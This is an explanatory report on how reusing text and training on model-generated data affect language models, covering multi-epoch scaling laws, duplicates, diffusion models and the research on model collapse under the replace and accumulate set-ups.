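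One of their results is less impressive than it looks, because they tuned the training for a small dataset but kept the original settings for the large one they compared it with. They continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2%. Smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and might well have raised the score on 73 billion too.

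### A scaling law with a penalty

Lovelace and colleagues turned overfitting into a term of the scaling law. They fitted the ordinary law to runs of one epoch, used it to calculate what the loss of each longer run would have been if every repeated token had been new, and subtracted that from the actual loss. The excess grew faster than the number of repeats. It was also larger for bigger models and for smaller texts, which led them to

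L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last adds the increase in loss from overfitting. On their own multi-epoch runs, this law accounts for 99% of the variation in loss, against 58% for the 2023 formula. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which were not used to design the law, the figures are 96% and 87%.

With the fitted constants for standard weight decay, only two terms depend on the number of epochs when a model with 250 million parameters is trained on 200 million tokens of text.

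| Epochs | Loss from limited data | Loss from overfitting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

The sum is lowest at eight epochs and is higher at sixteen than at four. A developer with computation left over at eight epochs should enlarge the model instead of adding more passes. Larger models overfit more, but with a fixed amount of computation, doubling the model's size leaves enough for only about half as many passes. With these constants, halving the repeats divides the penalty by 3.2, while doubling the model multiplies it by only 2.5, so the penalty falls.

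Lovelace and colleagues compared their scaling law with the Chinchilla law by training the models that each predicts to be best. With 500 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, following the Chinchilla law meant training for eight epochs and gave a perplexity of 18.95. When they doubled the computation, the same law led to ten epochs and a worse perplexity of 20.44. At this larger budget, their own law led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, which reached 17.73.

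This reverses the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who favoured smaller models and more epochs in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the scaling law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's runs instead of their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, which don't repeat any data. Once Lovelace and colleagues re-fitted them, the 2023 formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

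They also confirmed the value of strong weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P, measured in a simpler version of the law, by about 70%. In the example above, this raises the best number of epochs from 8 to 13 and reduces the lowest loss by about 0.04. Strong weight decay makes compute-optimal training on a single pass slightly worse, so it helps only once there is enough computation for repetition to matter. For 250 million tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. With three times that much computation, perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 without it.

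### Duplicates hidden in a corpus

These laws assume that a developer repeats the whole corpus evenly. Real collections also contain copies that filters have missed, so one page may appear hundreds of times among pages that appear once. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case separately, using models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with duplicates, 90% of the training tokens were new and 10% came from exact copies. The researchers varied only how concentrated the copies were, from a large pool of documents repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times.

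The damage was greatest when the repeated pool was of intermediate size. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, and a run without duplicates would have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. If the copies had merely been useless, they should have wasted closer to 10% of the computation, so they must have interfered with learning from the rest of the data. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression, where a model with limited capacity loses some accuracy on new examples by fitting the repeated ones. On this view, a very small pool does less damage because memorising it takes little capacity, and a large pool does less because the model sees each document too few times to memorise it.

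The loss rose by only 1.0 to 4.2% at the peaks. That corresponds to a lot of computation because loss falls slowly as computation grows. The conversion relies on a curve fitted to only six runs, so the figure of one third is less certain than the existence of a peak.

The number of repeats that did the most damage fell as the models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest to 155 for the largest. If the trend continued, the number would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters. For 70 billion it would be less than one, which is impossible, so the trend can't continue that far. Still, the trend is a reason for developers to remove exact duplicates before they repeat a corpus on purpose.

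### Diffusion models

Some researchers propose switching to masked diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model rarely faces the same exercise twice. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models of both types, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code. It reports that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones after enough repetition, and that this happens sooner with larger models and later with more text.

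The main objection is that such comparisons put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues trained both types, with 257 million parameters each, on 100 million tokens. With weight decay at 0.1, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, its loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the two are about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, which ordinary models can also use. Xu and colleagues' test used a hundredth as much text as the Python comparison, so its result may not apply there.

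Hiding tokens seems to help a little in its own right. When Xu and colleagues added masked copies of each passage to ordinary training, on top of strong weight decay, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which lowered their best loss from 4.015 at epoch 16 to 3.841 at epoch 28. But their weight decay was only 0.033, and a stronger setting might have produced part of that gain without the random tokens.

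### What reuse would add to the stock

Under the 2023 formula, training for ten epochs on 100 trillion distinct tokens would be equivalent to training once on 780 trillion, and endless repetition would be equivalent to 1,640 trillion. Compared with the 300 trillion in the forecast, the first figure would delay the data wall by 13 months and the second by just under two years. Kim and colleagues' multipliers should apply on top of ordinary repetition, because their baseline already repeats its text. Applied to 300 trillion tokens, the multiplier for their best single model would delay the wall by 10 months, the one for their ensemble of five by 18 months, and the extrapolated limit of 5.17 by 23 months.

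Developers could not get these gains as soon as text ran short, because the gains depend on models far larger than the usual rule recommends for the amount of text. Kim and colleagues trained their largest model for eight passes over 200 million tokens. This took about 1,100 times the computation of a single compute-optimal pass, and their ensemble took about ten times as much as that. At the same ratio, training the single model on 100 trillion tokens would take over 3 × 10^30 FLOP, about 17 times the largest run that Epoch AI expected power and chip supplies to allow by 2030. Developers with less computation available would gain less.

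Applying these results to the stock of public text also requires a large extrapolation, because that stock is more than 60,000 times larger than the largest set Kim and colleagues used. It is unclear even whether larger datasets tolerate more repetition or less. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites theoretical work in which they tolerate more, but Lovelace and colleagues' constants for standard weight decay imply the opposite. For a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of text, those constants imply that even a second pass would do more harm than good, whereas their constants for strong weight decay would allow about six passes. The results differ because of the exponent γ, which is 0.64 in the fit for standard weight decay and 1.04 in the fit for strong weight decay. When model and text grow in proportion, the penalty for repetition grows if γ is below 1 and shrinks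 if it is above 1. Lovelace and colleagues warn that their exponents may not hold at the scale of the largest models.

The most reassuring evidence from bigger models is still Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch result. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 benefited from up to 12 epochs, but the repeated text was synthetic.

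## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on their own output?

Human text loses value each time a developer reuses it, but a model can generate new text indefinitely. The harshest form of recursive training is the replace set-up, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, which replaces all older data. Models trained this way usually get worse, and two small examples that don't involve a neural network show part of the reason.

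### Rare words disappear

Suppose a model is a table of word frequencies, and it writes by drawing words at random in those proportions. A word with a probability of 0.001 should occur about once in a sample of 1,000 words, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model's table is made by counting the words in that sample, a missing word gets a probability of zero, so neither that model nor any later one will produce it.

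The word could also occur twice by chance, which would double its probability in the next model. Gains and losses cancel on average, so the expected frequency never changes. But a word can't return once its frequency reaches zero, so after enough rounds only one word is left. The chance that a particular word is the one left equals its original frequency.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a rare word occurs m times in the original text and every later sample is the same size, the chance that it has vanished after k rounds is close to

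e^(−m·g_k), with g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

After many rounds, g_k is roughly 2/k, so the number of rounds before a word disappears is about proportional to how often it originally occurred.

| Occurrences in the original text | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

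A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no text becomes impossible. But the same process can make rare phrases, facts and constructions so improbable that the model hardly ever writes them.

### Variety shrinks

The other example starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of how spread out its values are). In each round, we draw 100 numbers from the current distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is slightly closer to the sampled values than the true mean is. On average, each new variance is therefore only 99% of the previous one, and about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs in which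 the variance happens to grow pull the average up.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, yet Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance of any single chain still shrinks to zero. This happens because the changes from each round multiply. If one round raises the variance by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, 99% of the original variance is left. With the correction, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, so the bias speeds up collapse but does not cause it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise found that biased estimates make the loss of diversity worse.

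In both examples, larger samples slow the damage. The number of rounds before the variance collapses grows in proportion to the number of samples per round, so a loop with a million samples per round would need roughly a million rounds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large. Sampling error alone therefore cannot explain why neural networks trained on large samples often get worse within ten rounds.

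### Other errors, and two stages of collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which formally defined model collapse, identifies three causes. It treats the sampling error in the two examples as the main cause and calls it statistical approximation error. The second, functional expressivity error, arises when a model is too simple for its data. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts many values in the valley between them. By itself, this error does damage only in the first generation, since the next bell curve can match the first one perfectly. The third, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in the optimisation method, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Because a larger sample doesn't reduce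 it, it is a plausible cause of rapid decline.

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the next model's training set. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. Early collapse is easy to miss because loss is averaged over all tokens, and few of them come from rare content.

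Their proofs cover a discrete distribution, like the table of words, and a normal distribution in any number of dimensions. Both proofs assume that each generation trains only on output from the newest model. In *Author Correction*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the symbols used for this condition in the original article.

### The OPT-125m experiment

For their test on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already pre-trained. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller dataset, in this case a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They did not train a language model from scratch, citing the computation and carbon emissions involved.

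To make each new dataset, the researchers cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the latest model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which together were as long as the original dataset. The prompts always came from human text, so even in this loop the generated data still depended partly on human writing. Sample outputs run from generation 0, which was trained on the real articles, to generation 9. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

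Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the real wikitext2 articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. In the version with no original data, each model trained for five epochs, and the paper reports a drop in performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the model trained on real text scored 34, this most plausibly means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. That is an increase in loss of 0.46 to 0.60, which is large compared with the 0.08 reduction from a hundredfold increase in computation under the Chinchilla law. A perplexity in that range is still much better than 115, so the later models learned part of the task from generated text.

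In the other version, the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation and trained for ten epochs. They describe the resulting degradation as minor. The number of epochs changed along with the data, so the two versions are not perfectly comparable, but the result was an early sign that a small amount of human text can greatly reduce degradation.

Given a passage on medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with Perpendicular Revival architecture. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers also scored the generated text with the original model. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, as expected if they were forgetting rare content. They also produced more text that the original model would almost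 never have written, so they were adding mistakes of their own.

Repeated phrases do not explain the decline. When Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty for repeating phrases, perplexity was double that of the original runs.

The experiment generated text with beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This probably made the decline faster, because beam search favours typical text, so some of the rare content was missing from the data for reasons other than sampling error. The experiment refutes the strongest optimistic prediction, that a token is worth the same whether a person or a model wrote it. It is weaker evidence of how fast models would decline if they were trained repeatedly on text generated by ordinary random sampling.

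In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained every language model from scratch instead of fine-tuning it, using logical expressions that a program can check. According to later papers, the expressions stayed correct but became less diverse, until the models produced only a handful of distinct strings.

### Choosing the better-looking samples

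People who generate images or text rarely use everything a model produces. They pick the best results, or change a setting to keep the model close to its most typical output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied how these choices affect models trained repeatedly on their own output. They trained image models from scratch in each generation, mainly on 70,000 photographs of faces and 60,000 handwritten digits, and measured quality separately from diversity. They named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They define it as a growing distance between a model's output and the real data, which is broader than the loss of rare content.

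When models were trained only on synthetic data, with no selection, the quality and diversity of their images fell. Faint cross-hatched patterns in the faces they produced grew stronger with each generation, and by generation 10 the digits were illegible. When the researchers made the models favour typical images, quality held up or improved, but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed readable but became more alike, approaching a single version of each numeral.

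Selection can shrink the variance of a normal distribution much faster than sampling error does. Alemohammad and colleagues represent selection by a number λ, which multiplies the variance each time the model generates data. With λ at 0.9, only 35% of the variance is left on average after ten rounds. With 100 samples per round, sampling error alone takes 100 rounds to remove about as much, and it takes far longer with larger samples, whereas the effect of selection doesn't depend on sample size. Shumailov and colleagues' loops used beam search, which is a strong form of selection, although Alemohammad and colleagues describe those loops as free of it.

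"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" also tested two loops that included real images. Adding the same fixed set of real images in every generation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, a finding that later work on accumulating data disputes. Adding fresh real images in every generation could stop it. Quality then settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and synthetic data, regardless of how good the first model was. In simulations with normal distributions, a modest amount of synthetic data helped, because it carried over information from real data that earlier models had seen. Synthetic data did harm beyond a certain amount, and that amount was smaller when synthetic samples were selected more strictly for quality.

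### Code models trained on their own code

Larger language models show the same decline. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested four code-writing models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, and the researchers selected 5,000 of them and fine-tuned the model on these for 3,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests in HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems.

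| Model | Before | After round 1, no filter | After round 5, no filter | After round 5, only code that compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 17.1 |

All four models ended far below where they started, but in three of them about two thirds or more of the total drop came in the first round, before errors could build up over generations. Part of the damage may be ordinary overfitting. Even at eight programs per step, 3,000 steps would mean almost five passes over the data, and the training loss after one round was between 0.04 and 0.20, low enough to suggest memorisation. Fine-tuning the same models on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the drop occurs regardless of who wrote the code. Qwen2.5-Coder, which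 lost most of its ability in later rounds, is the best evidence here of compounding errors.

Filtering the programs changed the scores but did not prevent the decline. One filter kept only code that compiles, which is a weak test because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In one sample of code that had passed this filter, 12% of programs ran without an error, and another 76% stopped because they could not import a library. Song and colleagues also had each model score its own programs and kept the top quarter. This gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On another set of problems, though, two of those three did worse than with no filter, and the models' scores for their own code rose as its correctness fell. Song and colleagues prove that when a model rates all of its typical output about equally highly, training on the output it selects reduces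 to training without a filter.

### Which parts of language go first

Judging by the table of word frequencies, rare things should disappear first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this on English grammar in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on those passages. Because every generation started from the same pre-trained model, damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

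Researchers sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and measured the variety within each quarter of the list. By generation 10 of the Llama runs, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common kept 88%. Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Rarer irregular verb forms also disappeared sooner. The models replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by generation 3, while "went" mostly survived to the end.

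Guo and colleagues compare this to how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. In iterated learning experiments, one person learns an artificial language and produces the examples from which the next person learns. Under some assumptions, the language eventually reflects what the learners were already inclined to believe, whatever the starting data. If models behave similarly, the output of repeated training eventually reflects the model's own biases more than human text.

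They also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For Llama, the decay was not steady, as the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 before falling to 0.31 by generation 10. Discarding a random 30% of the passages made no difference, but keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most informative and coherent held the score at 0.48. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* goes further and predicts that learners can settle on structured data without degrading, but its networks are much simpler than language models.

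Guo and colleagues' method itself caused some of the loss of rare constructions. They made the models favour likely tokens and, at each step, excluded the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. Like selecting typical images, this removes rare content whatever the sample size. The order of the losses they found is therefore more informative than the speed.

### Repeated random numbers

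The way a program handles random numbers can also make a loop collapse quickly. When a model generates text, a program uses random numbers to choose each token according to its probability. Researchers often fix the seed, the number from which the program calculates these random numbers, so that they can repeat a run exactly. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that this can cause collapse when researchers use vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If a researcher sends vLLM a batch of prompts with a single seed, every prompt gets the same random number at each position in the text.

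The random seed used for sampling can favor certain tokens at a given position, so they appear there in many unrelated passages. Fine-tuning on those passages makes the tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, it favors the same tokens again, and they are chosen even more often. Liu and Han separated the effect of reusing seeds from that of fine-tuning by changing only the seeds in three-generation runs. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

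| Seeds | StableLM-2 1.6B | StableLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, reused every generation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One for the whole batch, new every generation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| One for each prompt, reused every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One for each prompt, new every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the researchers both shared a seed across prompts and reused it. It did not appear when they lowered the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour likely tokens, to 0.7. In the collapsed chain of the smaller model, one phrase appeared in every passage. When each prompt got its own seed, the phrase still appeared in 46% of passages, because training had already encoded it in the model's parameters.

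Some published results may contain this artefact. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released in 2025 from a recursive experiment with Google's Gemma 2 27B. In one set, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that a single batch with a shared seed would produce. It is unknown how far this affected the experiment's conclusions. The artefact cannot explain the results for OPT-125m, which were generated with beam search, a method that uses no random numbers.

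Recursive training still harmed the models after the seeds were corrected. Of the eight models Liu and Han tested, five drifted slowly. Over three generations, their perplexity rose by at least a third and at most about doubled. The other three became incoherent, and one of them eventually produced strings of brackets and punctuation. Almost all of its four-word sequences were still unique, so a researcher who measured only diversity would have missed the collapse.

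### When the result applies

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that in simple cases the loop is certain to collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the researcher keeps the old data. For example, if the sample for the normal distribution starts at 100 and doubles every round, with the bias corrected, the median chain keeps about 98% of its variance no matter how many rounds follow. Language model developers also have no reason to discard their human text, and keeping it changes the outcome.

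Collapse also requires the lack of an effective outside check on the models' output. The proofs assume that each model trains on everything the last one produced. Song and colleagues show that a poor filter may not be enough to prevent collapse, and that a filter based on the model's own preferences can reduce variety faster than using no filter.

Finally, sampling error takes many generations to do much damage. Suppose a developer trained five generations of models, each on as much text as the original corpus. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a fact that occurred once in that corpus would have a 73% chance of disappearing. The chance would be 4% for a fact that occurred ten times and negligible for one that occurred a hundred times. Selecting typical output does more damage over so few generations. With λ at 0.9, it would remove about 41% of the variance in five generations, even with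 an unlimited sample.

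## Does collapse still happen when human data is kept?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the replace set-up with one in which each model trains on the original human data plus the output of all earlier models. Replacing data made every kind of model they tried worse, while accumulating it prevented most or all of the damage, even though the human share kept shrinking. If every generation adds as much text as the original corpus, only a tenth of the data is human by the tenth generation.

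### Why old data limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy measurements. Suppose the human data consist of T measurements. Each pairs d input numbers with a label, which is a fixed linear function of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected squared error, apart from noise that nobody could predict, is

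V = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

To make synthetic data, the first model labels the same T inputs, and the researcher adds fresh noise of the same size. Under replacement, the second model fits only these new labels. It keeps the first model's error and adds an independent error of its own, also V on average. Each later model does the same, so the expected error of model n is nV.

Under accumulation, model n fits n blocks of labels for the same inputs. The best fit to all the blocks together is the average of the best fits to each one. Call model n's error δ_n, and call the error that the noise in block n would cause by itself e_n. Model i − 1 wrote the labels in block i, so fitting that block alone would give an error of δ_(i−1) + e_i. Averaging over the blocks gives

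δ_n = (1/n)·[(δ_0 + e_1) + (δ_1 + e_2) + … + (δ_(n−1) + e_n)], with δ_0 = 0

Multiplying by n and subtracting the same equation for n − 1 leaves δ_n = δ_(n−1) + e_n/n. Model n still inherits all of its predecessor's error, but the older data dilute the new noise by a factor of n. Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², so the expected error is

V·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error as a multiple of V. The third column covers a variant of replacement in which model n trains on n times as much data, all of it from model n − 1. The last column shows what the error would be if every block had been new human data.

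| Generation | Replace | Replace, growing sample | Accumulate | New human data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 | 0 |

The third column shows that larger samples slow the growth of the error but do not stop it, so keeping the old data must be part of what stops it. In this model, the error stays bounded even when each generation adds a large amount of synthetic data. If every generation doubles the total amount of data, the sum comes to only 1.5, because a large sample follows the model that generated it more closely than a small one does.

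These errors are averages over many possible runs, but a developer gets only one run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages are therefore a poor guide. Ott answers this objection for linear regression and normal distributions by proving that individual runs also converge with probability one.

### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. In each generation, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. The next model trained for one pass on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals. The table gives the models' loss on stories like the originals.

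| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 design, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 design, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 design, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

At the lower temperature, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by generation 10, a perplexity of about 19,000. Accumulation still prevented this collapse, even though sampling at that temperature strongly favors typical text. The growing-sample variant, tested on the smallest model at normal temperature, had a loss of 2.18 in generation 4. More data therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, and keeping the old stories accounts for the rest.

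The accumulating models improved with each generation, but the fourth also trained for four times as long as the first. Another of the paper's tests suggests that the extra training mattered more than the synthetic data. With only a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28 by generation 4. Three passes over the same fifth, with no synthetic stories, gave 1.99 and took less computation than accumulation.

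TinyStories is also an odd stand-in for human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it. The stories have a small vocabulary and few rare facts to lose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their text with vLLM, the program in which Liu and Han found the problem with repeated random numbers. If Gerstgrasser's team reused a shared seed, that problem caused some of the damage under replacement.

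The molecule test used GeoDiff, a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, and started from 40,000 real shapes. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the model's loss jumped in the first synthetic generation and then changed little, but when synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed about level for all eight generations.

The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and learn to rebuild them, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models eventually generated one face over and over. Under accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and accessories gradually disappeared from the generated faces. The models hadn't completely lost these details, because they could still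 rebuild glasses and hats when given a real photograph that contained them. A language model that lost rare facts in this way might still recognise them in a document but leave them out of the text it generates to train its successor.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss a 2023 experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which image models deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. This seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as many synthetic images as the collection already held. The linear regression analysis has no such threshold, so its bound on error may not apply to neural networks when synthetic data is added fast enough.

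### A fixed training budget

Accumulating data takes more and more compute, because the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?*. All the data stay in a growing pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. By generation 10, human data make up a tenth of that sample on average.

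They first repeated the plain comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. For a normal distribution with 100 numbers per generation, they proved that accumulation leaves 98.4% of the variance on average, however long the loop runs. The expected squared error of the mean settles at 1.64 times that of the first model, again almost exactly π²/6. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of prompts and answers. Loss rose when they replaced the data and held steady when they accumulated it. Liu and Han found their duplicated texts in data from this group's Gemma 2 27B runs, so reused seeds may have exaggerated the damage under replacement, though they less easily explain the steady loss under accumulation.

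Kazdan and colleagues found that with the fixed budget, loss on human data rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement. It usually levelled off, at a higher plateau than under full accumulation. They found this in five settings, from linear regression to language models trained on TinyStories. No proof guaranteed such a plateau when the results came out, and a slow enough rise would look flat over the number of generations they ran.

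The compromise is probably closest to what happens when a developer collects text from a web filling up with model output, since training budgets are limited. It is still pessimistic in one way, because Kazdan and colleagues sampled at random, while developers filter heavily.

### Bounded error can still be worse than human data

The main objection to these results is that avoiding collapse is a low standard. In the regression table, the generation 10 model has an error of 1.55 after training on ten blocks of data, nine of them synthetic. Ten blocks of new human data would have given an error of 0.10, about fifteen times less. Even keeping the first model, whose error was 1, would have been better. Synthetic data never improves a model in that setting, and the theorem only limits the harm to the equivalent of losing about 39% of the original measurements.

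Kazdan and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a language model, on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 human examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic examples lowered the loss. With more human examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised it, and sets containing only human examples were more valuable than mixtures with ten times as many human examples. If this held in pre-training, a developer would gain more from finding and removing synthetic text than from collecting more human text. But fine-tuning teaches a model a particular style of answer, so even a small amount of text in another style may disrupt it more than it would disrupt pre-training.

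The same experiment tested whether the number of human examples or their share of the mixture matters more. The number alone accounted for 59% of the variation in loss, and the share alone for 34%. Both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference matters for the forecasts because a developer who keeps the old human text preserves the number of human documents, even as the growth of model-written text pushes their share towards zero.

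*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic theoretical result. It shows that, for a form of regression, even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with a bounded error, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, investigated how much synthetic data is safe in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0 to 50% synthetic examples. The five tasks ranged from school mathematics to reading comprehension. In each of up to three rounds, the current model generated the synthetic examples, which were used unfiltered. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data. Beyond 30%, it fell by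 8 to 15% even in the larger models. Mathematical reasoning declined most and common sense least. The 12-billion-parameter model tolerated about twice the synthetic share that the smallest one did.

The results don't establish 20% as a general safety limit. Synthetic examples seem to have replaced human ones rather than being added to them, so some of the decline may come from having fewer human examples. A run with the same cut in human data but no synthetic replacements would have separated this effect from that of the synthetic data. About 180 of the roughly 300 runs used a single model size and one round of training, and the comparison of sizes relied mostly on mathematics. Du and colleagues also report that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three generations before accuracy fell, which is hard to establish in an experiment with at most three rounds.

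The share of synthetic data a model can tolerate also depends on the training method. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in which models withstood 2.3 times as much synthetic data when the loss gave less weight to tokens they already predicted confidently.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and counted eight definitions. They judged which kinds of collapse are likely under conditions they consider realistic: computation and data keep growing, data quality improves, and synthetic text accumulates alongside human text while the human share falls.

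| What counts as collapse | What Schaeffer and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Error on human data rises catastrophically | It will not happen |
| Error grows without limit | It will not happen |
| Error is at all higher than with human data alone | No separate forecast |
| Output loses its variety and converges on a point | Total collapse would take far too long to matter |
| More data improves models at a different rate | It may happen, in ways still unknown |
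| Whole kinds of content vanish or blur together | Some will, but the extent is unclear |
| Rare content vanishes | Some will, but the extent is unclear |
| Models produce content that real data would never contain | No separate forecast |

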